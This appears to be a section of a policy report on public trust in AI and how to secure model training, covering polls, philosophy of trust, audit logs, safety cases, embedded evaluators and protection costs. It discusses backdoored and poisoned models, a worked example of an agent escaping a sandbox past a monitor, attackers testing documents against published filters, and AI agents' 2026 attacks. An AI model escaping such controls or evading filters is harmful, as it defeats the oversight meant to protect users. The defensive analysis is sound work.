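| Companies that develop and use AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 8% | 25% | 59% |
| Businesses that use AI | Gallup, May 2025 | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 3% | 21% | 74% |
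| The US government as regulator | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5% | 20% | 67% |

The reported level of trust depends largely on whether the answers in the middle column count as trust. Gallup counts "some" as trust and reports 31 per cent for businesses. By the same method, trust in companies in Pew's survey would be 33 per cent instead of 8. "Some of the time" may be the most sensible answer to the question about information, since a careful person might trust a chatbot for a pancake recipe but not for advice about chest pains.

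Americans had even less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in the companies to behave well. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62 to 67 per cent, while the figure for companies stayed at 59. Yet in September, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. A person can want AI companies to be regulated and still doubt that the present government would do it well.

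Trust in businesses has since slipped to 27 per cent, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). That is four points lower than the year before but still above the 21 per cent of 2023. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Young adults had become more familiar with AI over the same period, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their distrust.

### Questions about security

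None of these questions mentions training. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues comes closest, with a list of 13 risks. Cybersecurity came top, with 85 per cent of people at least moderately concerned, but the examples were hacking and malware, and the list did not include tampering with a model's data or weights.

Other surveys cover different kinds of security. In October 2026, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This concerns attacks by AI rather than attacks on it. The polling firm Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that the share who said yes fell from 50 to 47 per cent in a year. That question is about confidentiality,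 and a model could protect personal data and still contain a backdoor.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a daily question from November, is too general to help because answers may reflect anything respondents dislike about these people, including their politics and wealth.

A pollster would learn more by asking people whether they had ever thought that someone might secretly change what a chatbot tells them than by asking how worried they are about it. Most would probably say they were very worried, as they do about nearly every risk that pollsters describe to them.

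### The argument that papers leave out

Papers on secure training rarely explain how it would lead to public trust. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can be widely useful only if the public trusts it.
2. If people learned that somebody had compromised a model's training, they would stop trusting it.
3. Securing the training therefore builds public trust, or at least preserves it.

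The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Avoiding a scandal may preserve existing trust, but it can't build trust among people who never had any. To gain trust, they would have to know that the training was secure and care about it.

### Using AI without trusting it

IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that distrust makes it harder for AI companies to get the additional customers and data centre permits they need to justify their valuations. Distrust also leads to demands for stricter regulation, as banks found after 2008.

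So far, customers haven't stayed away. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In Pew's February survey, 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

That 49 per cent and the 59 per cent with little confidence in AI companies could be mostly different people, so the two figures together prove less than they seem to. They add up to 108, which means the overlap could be as small as 8 per cent of adults. The minimum overlap is larger in a February poll by YouGov (2026), in which 63 per cent had used AI and 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all. At least 21 per cent must be in both groups.

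According to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don’t trust it*, 10.5 million people in Australia use ChatGPT, but only 4 per cent of respondents in the privacy regulator's survey thought AI companies worthy of their trust. That share of Australian adults would be fewer than a million people.

Use of AI has also grown while trust in it has fallen. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and again two years later. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems dropped from 52 to 43 per cent, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent. People who trust AI do use it more, but the correlation is 0.48, which when squared means that trust statistically accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in use. Part of the correlation probably reflects use increasing trust, since people may come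 to trust a tool because it has been useful.

People have ordinary reasons for using things they don't trust. The task may not matter much, they may be able to check the answer, or an employer may expect it. Some depend on AI more than they should, and more trust would not help them. Two in three employees in the Melbourne survey had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

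The first step is more convincing over the longer term. Michele Levine, who runs the Australian polling firm Roy Morgan, says that distrust of Google "doesn't mean everyone stops using Google tomorrow". In her view, it means customers forgive less and leave sooner when a good alternative appears.

It also holds better for voters than for users. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still oppose a data centre, and more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). But better protection for checkpoints would not address any of the objections listed there, which are high electricity bills, heavy water use and a lack of permanent jobs.

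### What incidents do to trust

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone compromising the training of a major commercial model, so nobody has measured how that would affect public trust. The closest large-scale events are the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and polls taken around that time gave conflicting results.

In a poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent saw AI's effect on society as negative, three points more than in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The rise is weak evidence, because chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points with samples of this size, and the August poll also came after the Hugging Face attack. Quinnipiac found little change between March and late September in the share who expected AI to do them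 more harm than good, which stood at 53 per cent.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that attitudes are improving. In early October, 46 per cent viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. Views on the pace of development appear stable. In February, nearly two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64 per cent gave much the same answer in a poll published in October (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

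Perhaps the incidents frightened people and good news reassured them, or perhaps most had already made up their minds. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) used interviews that began on 5 July, before the attack, and ended on 1 August, after the public had heard of it. Comparing early and late respondents might give a better answer, although they came from an online panel, not a random sample.

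Driverless cars are a clearer case. In late 2017 the American Automobile Association found that 63 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The figure was 73 per cent later that spring and 71 per cent a year later. One widely reported death may have moved opinion by about ten points, though other news about driverless cars could have contributed.

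In laboratory experiments, people have also judged machines harshly for making mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. People who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

Customers seem more forgiving of companies that lose their data. In a RAND Corporation survey published in 2016, only 11 per cent of Americans notified of a breach stopped dealing with the company. Ramkumar Janakiraman and colleagues studied a retailer in 2018 and found that customers spent less after a breach, but that many switched to one of the retailer's sales channels that the breach had not affected.

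Compromised training might do more damage than a data breach. A customer whose card number leaks can get a new card, but someone who learns that a chatbot was secretly trained to promote a politician's interests has reason to doubt every answer it gave her. The second step of the argument is therefore plausible, but evidence from comparable cases doesn't support a claim as strong as "stop trusting it".

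People lose trust when they find out about a compromise, which may be years after it happens or never. A company that cares only about public trust can therefore protect it by preventing backdoors or, at less expense, by keeping quiet about them.

### Labels, disclosure and things people can't see

IPS Journal's writer also compares AI with technologies that lost public support. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany closed all its nuclear power stations. But trust in genetically modified food fell without any comparable disaster. By 2014 only 37 per cent of Americans thought such food was safe, compared with about 88 per cent of scientists in a survey. By 2020 the public figure was 27 per cent, though part of that fall may come from the question, since the 2020 survey let people answer that they didn't know enough. If the scientists were right, the public distrusted food that was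 safe, and it could distrust a securely trained model too.

Gillespie and colleagues estimated how strongly different factors predict trust in AI. Confidence in laws and institutions was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, followed by expected benefits at 0.23 and knowledge of AI at 0.11. Concern about risks had a coefficient of only −0.08. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because "confidence in institutions" included confidence in companies and governments to develop and use AI in the public interest, which is already close to trusting AI. The researchers also caution that such models don't establish causes. But if the ranking is roughly right, reducing one technical risk that few people have heard of will have little direct effect on trust.

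Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to agree that safety measures alone will not earn the public's trust. In a social media post that Common Dreams quotes, he called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He did not think publicity would change it, and named "actually curing cancer" as one of the few things that might.

In the Melbourne survey, 83 per cent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if organisations took steps such as monitoring its accuracy. The most popular of the eight steps was the right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86 per cent, and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party, at 74 per cent. The question was hypothetical, and it is easy for respondents to agree that such steps would reassure them.

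Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested a label more directly in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a real Swiss label for digital services. The label made people more willing to trust and use AI, particularly in high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy but would help less in judging how well a model worked. In 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues found that people choosing among imaginary internet-connected devices preferred those with a security label and would pay more for them. A label for secure training might well have a similar effect.

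A label can also persuade people when it shouldn't. Websites displayed the TRUSTe seal to show that they respected privacy. Benjamin Edelman, an economist with no connection to the polling firm, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had more reason to want the seal, and the checks were too weak to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases.

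Publishing details instead of a seal has mixed effects on trust. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) ran an experiment with 103 students in an online course where an algorithm adjusted their peer grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got a short explanation of the procedure. Adding the raw grades and the details of the adjustment lowered their trust again. The explanations made no difference for students who got the grade they expected.

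Disclosing the use of AI sometimes lowers trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people had less trust in professors, managers, investment funds and others who admitted using AI. It made no difference whether the admission was voluntary. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed them, so anyone likely to be caught was still better off admitting it. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that readers also had less trust in news articles labelled as AI-written, although they didn't rate them as less accurate. Listing each article's sources removed most of the effect.

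These experiments tested disclosures that someone used AI, not disclosures about how a model was trained. If a developer publishes a frank report on its data filters, readers may remember the poisoned data that got through. The developer might gain more by giving readers something they can check, which worked for the news articles.

### Trust or mere reliance

Even when a label works, we still don't know what kind of confidence it has produced. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. For example, shoppers who no longer trust each other not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on security guards to deter poisoners. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while expecting that they won't. When trust fails, people can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours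 relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so if he had slept in, they would only have been disappointed.

On this view, securing a training run mostly gives people grounds for reliance. Like the guards in the shop, logs and two-person approvals are valuable because they work even if an engineer has no good will. A user trusts the company, in Baier's sense, only if she thinks it cares what happens to her, and a digital signature on a checkpoint isn't evidence that it does.

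Baier also proposed testing existing trust by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A company fails this test if its customers are loyal only because they don't know how little it checks.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen disagrees that trust always involves good will and argues that people also trust objects. A climber trusts her rope when she stops thinking about whether it will hold, and people can feel something like betrayal when a phone they rely on heavily fails. If Nguyen is right, users can trust a chatbot itself, and many do so whenever they copy an answer without rereading it. His account gives a better reason to secure training than Baier's does, because a hidden change does most harm to people who have stopped checking.

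Mark Ryan takes the opposite position in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Some philosophers hold that trust requires good will, and others that it requires someone who can be held responsible. Ryan argues that nobody can trust AI under either theory, because it has no feelings towards its users and can't be held responsible for what it does. A third group treats trust as a prediction based on past performance. AI could qualify under that theory, but Ryan thinks the theory describes only reliance. He wants people to speak of reliable AI and to keep trust for the organisations and people responsible for it, so that they can't pass their responsibility on to a machine.

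Ryan's worry is reasonable, and it overlaps with Metzinger's complaint about the label "trustworthy AI". But changing the word won't change how people behave with a program that answers in friendly sentences. Ryan's proposal also makes less practical difference than it might seem, because someone who accepts it still wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. They would just describe a reassuring answer as evidence about the developer.

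### Whether more trust is the right aim

Onora O'Neill doubts that anyone should try to increase trust for its own sake. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she noted that people tell pollsters they distrust institutions and professions but continue to depend on them. She saw this more as widespread suspicion than as a collapse in trust, and her description fits the surveys on AI well. Fraudsters also want more trust, and in later work she argued that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy.

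O'Neill thinks people can place trust well only if they have evidence they can assess about whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the relevant matter. She thinks publishing large amounts of information often fails to provide that evidence, and that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. A developer could therefore keep its training data confidential and still deserve trust, if its statements about the data are true and someone suitable can check them.

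The obvious objection is that hardly anyone could assess evidence about a training run. According to an IPS Journal article, people can't evaluate safety claims about machine learning, so they judge the institutions instead. O'Neill could reply that patients choose surgeons without understanding surgery, because they can find out who trained them and whether they have lost their licence. But people would then need some way to judge the inspectors, and two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to do this job for AI.

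Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that when experts have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may start doing what outsiders can understand instead of what works best. For example, a security team that answers to the public could focus on how many vulnerabilities it fixes, which is easy to understand, and neglect a subtle weakness in a data filter that is harder to explain.

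Raising trust and giving people grounds to judge when it is deserved are different aims, and a measure that serves one can harm the other. If somebody has tampered with 20 of 100 models, and a badge that any developer can buy persuades people to trust all 100, a fifth of that trust is misplaced. A strict audit might instead pass 72 of the 80 sound models and 2 of the 20 bad ones. People who relied on the audit would trust only 74 models, but fewer than 3 per cent of those would be bad. The audit would be unfair to the developers of the eight sound models it failed. A pollster who asked only how many people trusted AI would probably conclude that the badge had worked better.

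## Designing a training pipeline the public could have reason to trust

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact has no access to its training logs and no time to read an audit, and she knows that the company wants to keep her as a customer. She can have good reason to trust the training only if somebody else can check it and she can find out what they checked.

### What someone outside the company needs

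Evidence of how a model was trained has to be recorded during training, because once something has gone wrong, the developer knows what investigators are looking for and can alter its records. The developer therefore needs software that hashes each batch of data before the model sees it, signs each checkpoint, and writes both to storage that nobody can edit. Each day it could publish a single hash calculated from all of that day's records. The hash would reveal nothing about the data, but it would not match if the developer later gave investigators different records. A match would show that the records existed by the day the hash was published and have not been replaced since. A dishonest developer could still hash a false log, so someone also has to repeat a sample of the training steps to check the records.

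The person who checks the training pipeline should not work for the developer. An independent checker decides what to examine and keeps the fee and access even if the findings are bad. The developer has to provide accounts, read access to data and logs, computers for repeating training steps, and a way for employees to talk to the checker without asking their manager. The public would learn who did the checking, who paid for it, and what other business the checker does with the developer.

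People also need to know what the checker examined, since "the model passed an independent audit" could describe very different checks. It would be more useful to say "we repeated 2 per cent of the pretraining steps, read all the fine-tuning examples and did not examine reinforcement learning." The pharmacist may not know how to interpret this, but her professional body could. The developer would have to keep a complete list of the training stages, with the data, models and people involved in each, because otherwise nobody would notice if a stage had been left out. It would also have to show which checked model each product uses.

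When a check fails, the developer should tell the people who used the model, so it must be able to trace a problem forwards. If a model that scored answers during reinforcement learning turns out to have a backdoor, every model trained on its scores is suspect. OpenAI has proposed that developers should be able to find all such later uses of a misaligned model, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Once told, the pharmacist would know which versions had the fault and when, and could recheck advice she had passed on. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports a narrower duty to notify organisations whose systems a developer's models break into. This would not help a customer whose chatbot somebody had secretly altered.

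Somebody must also be able to stop a run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes the system OpenAI has built for this, called the Control Room. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the Control Room before the model answers. After an order to stop, the model stops answering within 35 seconds. If the Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests, so an intruder can't keep a run going by disabling it. This is a good design, but OpenAI controls it. The public would need to know who may order a stop, whether any of them work outside the company, and how often they have done so.

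### Safety cases

Even with complete logs, somebody has to decide whether a run is safe enough to continue. Industries such as nuclear power use safety cases to make such decisions. A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It presents evidence and explains why that evidence supports the claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed them for the most advanced AI models and counted training among the activities that a developer should be able to justify.

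Suppose a developer plans a reinforcement-learning run in which a coding agent solves problems inside a sandbox. With invented numbers, part of the safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The chance that the agent reaches an outside system without anyone stopping it is below 5 per cent for the whole run.
- **Argument:** The agent would have to break out of the sandbox and also get past the monitor.
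- **Evidence:** Testers tried to break out 300 times and never succeeded. In a separate test, the monitor stopped 98 of 100 staged escapes.

The sandbox test sounds convincing but would not be enough alone. If something never happens in n trials, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n, which here is 1 per cent. If the agent tries to escape 100 times during the run, the chance that it succeeds at least once could be as high as

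1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The monitor greatly lowers this risk. If it misses 2 per cent of escapes, each attempt has at most a 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 chance of getting past both defences, or about 2 per cent over 100 attempts. The claim seems to hold, but the miss rate was estimated from only 100 staged escapes and could plausibly be 7 per cent. The upper bound over 100 attempts would then be nearly 7 per cent, and the developer would have to test more or weaken the claim.

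The multiplication also assumes that the two defences fail independently, but an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. A reviewer should challenge that assumption, and the main advantage of a written safety case is that the reviewer can see the assumption. The example covers only escape. Showing that nobody had tampered with the scoring program would require other evidence, such as signed hashes of it and a record of who approved each change.

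### OpenAI's proposal and the objections from safety engineering

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new complexities as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

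Under OpenAI's plan, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would review training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model would have no incentive to disguise it. Developers would keep transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage. An urgent alert could pause a run automatically, and several senior managers would each have a veto. IT之家 adds that those in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

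Write-once transcripts and data reviews would also help protect integrity. But OpenAI designed the guidelines for models that misbehave, and limited them to reinforcement learning, so a safety case could follow them fully without mentioning poisoned text in pretraining. The people with vetoes would be the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom a chief executive could pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

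OpenAI has started to apply some of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York had already argued that AI developers were using the term "safety case" without adopting most of the method. Aerospace engineers base their argument that an aircraft is safe on decisions they made throughout its design and construction, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly waited until a model was finished, then argued that it was safe to release because their tests had found nothing wrong. This argument is particularly weak for backdoors, which such tests usually miss.

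They also object to writing separate safety cases for stages of a model's development, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's guidelines apply before and during a training run, which addresses the complaint about timing but not the one about splitting. The critics also fault a published example for basing the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two.

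Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves what a company has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both are partly right. Someone who has to write an argument for continuing will look for reasons to continue, so the company should also ask someone to write the argument against. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff describe beforehand how the run might go wrong.

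Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart. A bird flies into an engine by accident, but an attacker who plants a backdoor may have studied the filters meant to catch it. The developer would therefore have to revise a safety case for training whenever attackers learned something new.

### Who does the checking

An internal team knows the pipeline best and can start at once, but the company pays its salaries. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the remaining staff may well be more careful about what they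 tell evaluators.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company but for another organisation. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the most generous arrangement so far. The six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the cuts.

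Six people can't look at everything, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. He expects the researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

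OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms in detail. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

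Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual researchers too. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics raise similar points about access.

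More access alone would not be enough for evaluators to check integrity, because the agreements deal mainly with models that act against their developer's intentions. If an executive had ordered that a model be trained with a secret loyalty, the model would be doing what its developer intended, and an evaluator could answer every question in the agreement without finding the loyalty. Evaluators would also need a mandate to ask who had changed the data and on whose authority.

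A paid auditor can bring more staff, but its client may also be a valuable business partner. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should do this job.

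A state can demand access and doesn't depend on a company's fees, but at present it mostly relies on voluntary agreements. Under these, the American and British institutes have tested OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute combined two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. This was a serious finding, but it concerned a product rather than training. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to go further by having intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison their models. The main drawback of government testing is that a government might want a model to serve its own interests, and would then be a poor judge of whether somebody had tampered with it.

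Evaluators like METR could work with a state inspector, who would have the power to demand records that a company refuses to show. The evaluators could tell the inspector which records to ask for.

### What companies have promised and legislators have proposed

The promises of September 2026 reach training in different ways, and none of them gives an outsider the right to stop a run.

| Measure | Does it reach training? | Does it bind? | Position |
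|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators | Yes, evaluators may observe it | Voluntary | Six METR researchers had access by mid-October |
| OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators | Partly, through selected runs, data and checkpoints | Voluntary, apart from its contracts | Four agreements signed on 16 November |
| White House accord | Only as part of assessing safety controls | Voluntary | OpenAI cited it in announcing the agreements |
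| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI's endorsement does not specify | Only as law | OpenAI repeated its support on 9 September |
| California AB 1405 | It regulates auditors, not training | Only as law | Awaiting the governor's decision on 9 September |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could meet that commitment by letting outsiders test which requests its product refuses, without giving them access to the training data. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could define "independent assessments" more strictly, or in a way that is easier for the companies to meet.

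According to Lehane, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules for their independence, openness and accountability. Rules like these could prevent the sort of conflict that worries critics of Accenture, but registering auditors doesn't oblige a developer to hire one. A companion bill, SB 813, would have California designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane also says other states should adopt the safeguards shared by Illinois SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but he doesn't give the Illinois bill's terms, so readers can't judge its reach from his endorsement.

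An audit law affects training only if the rules the auditor applies cover training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. An auditor who checked OpenAI against that framework alone would have little reason to look at a training batch. Legislators who want audits of training would have to name the records a developer must keep and let the auditor repeat some of the training steps.

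### Secrecy and openness

If a developer publishes its data filters, outsiders can check whether the filters miss obviously poisoned documents or discard most Tamil pages. But attackers can also test their own documents privately against the filters until some get through. If a filter normally catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, this could cut the number an attacker has to plant by a factor of a thousand.

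Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have aimed for systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. A data filter normally has no key. The developer could make filtering less predictable, for example by choosing at random which of several filters each document must pass, but an attacker could still look for documents that pass all of them. Secrecy also gives less protection than companies may think, because insiders know the code and a foreign state may steal it.

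Some facts about a filter help the public more than they help an attacker. A developer could publish what the filter is for, how many documents it rejects in each language, and when somebody last tested it, while keeping secret the code and the examples that got through. But a high overall catch rate may hide a serious gap. Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 poisoned documents, 50 in each of 20 styles, and the filter catches 940. If 50 of the 60 misses are all the documents in one style, an attacker who uses that style will get past the filter every time, even though the published catch rate of 94 per cent is accurate. The auditor should tell the developer which style it is, and tell the public that one whole style got through and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

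Confidential audits with published findings apply the same idea to the whole pipeline, but what the public learns depends on who decides what is cut. In their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not reveal where it had done so (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*), so readers could not tell whether a cut was harmless or important. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect because Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

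Readers who know that something was cut from a report still lack the missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR later published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Readers then had to rely on METR's judgement. They would have better reason to do so if a second team, paid by somebody else, could see the full report and publicly say whether it agreed.

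As another partial answer, a developer could publish a filter after replacing it, which would let outsiders judge the developer's past work. This is safe only if the new filter doesn't share the old one's weaknesses, and it may, because developers seldom write software from scratch.

Openness can also fail when outsiders can't check what a company publishes. OpenAI has released figures showing improvements in its models' perplexity, but they come from its own internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An auditor who repeated one of the measurements would do more for the public than many more figures that nobody outside the company can check.

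### What protection costs

Some protection requires little extra computation. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. To filter out that text, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small language model to classify them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training needed. The filtered models did about as well as the others in unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

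This is good evidence that a developer can filter out a known subject with few drawbacks. It is weaker evidence that filtering would stop poisoning, because O'Brien and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove and nobody was writing documents to evade their filter. They did not test whether it would catch a backdoor hidden in cookery articles, or how filtering would affect a model hundreds of times larger. A filter for unknown poison has to flag far more text, and will probably reject more useful text as a result.

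Deterministic training can take much more computing resources. *DASH* reports that a widely used program for one part of the computation loses up to 37.9 per cent of its speed in deterministic mode, though the whole run slows down by less than that. Donaghy and colleagues needed about five times the computing resources of normal training to get identical results on any maker's chips.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) found that hardware protection on a single chip slowed typical requests to finished language models by less than 7 per cent. But in training, chips constantly exchange results, which protected chips have to encrypt and check. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that a training step on four protected chips took eight times as long on average as it did without protection, and more than 41 times as long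 in the worst case. Nvidia has designed newer chips to encrypt this traffic much faster, so these figures may already be out of date.

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring agents during reinforcement learning adds about 20 per cent to the computation the monitored models use to produce their answers. The added computation varies widely between tasks and doesn't apply to pretraining, in which the model takes no actions.

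The table applies some of these figures to a run the size of Olmo 3, assuming the percentages carry over to a different model. Nobody has tested whether they do.

| Protection | Extra cost for a run of $2.75 million |
|---|---|
| Filtering out a known subject | Under $28,000 |
| Partly repeating 5 per cent of the steps, as in Proof-of-Training-Steps | Under $55,000 |
| Exact results on any maker's chips, at five times the normal cost | $11 million |
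| Protected hardware, at the average eightfold slowdown | About $19 million |
| Two weeks with 1,024 idle chips, at two dollars per chip-hour | About $690,000 |

A sensible developer would start at the top of this table, with exact repetition on the same kind of chip. This would give an auditor most of the benefit for much less than $11 million, provided the auditor can use the same hardware.

The cost given for a pause is a maximum, because a company can use the chips for something else, as Anthropic did. Two idle weeks would cost $67 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips at the same price. The lost time may matter more than the money if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

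Researchers' time is harder to measure. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. If staff submit 200 changes a day and a second person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take 33 hours, or the full working day of about four engineers. The reviewers would have to understand the training code well, so they are the engineers the company would most want for other work. The reviews would also catch ordinary mistakes, which would save part of the time spent on reviewing.

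### Who pays and who benefits

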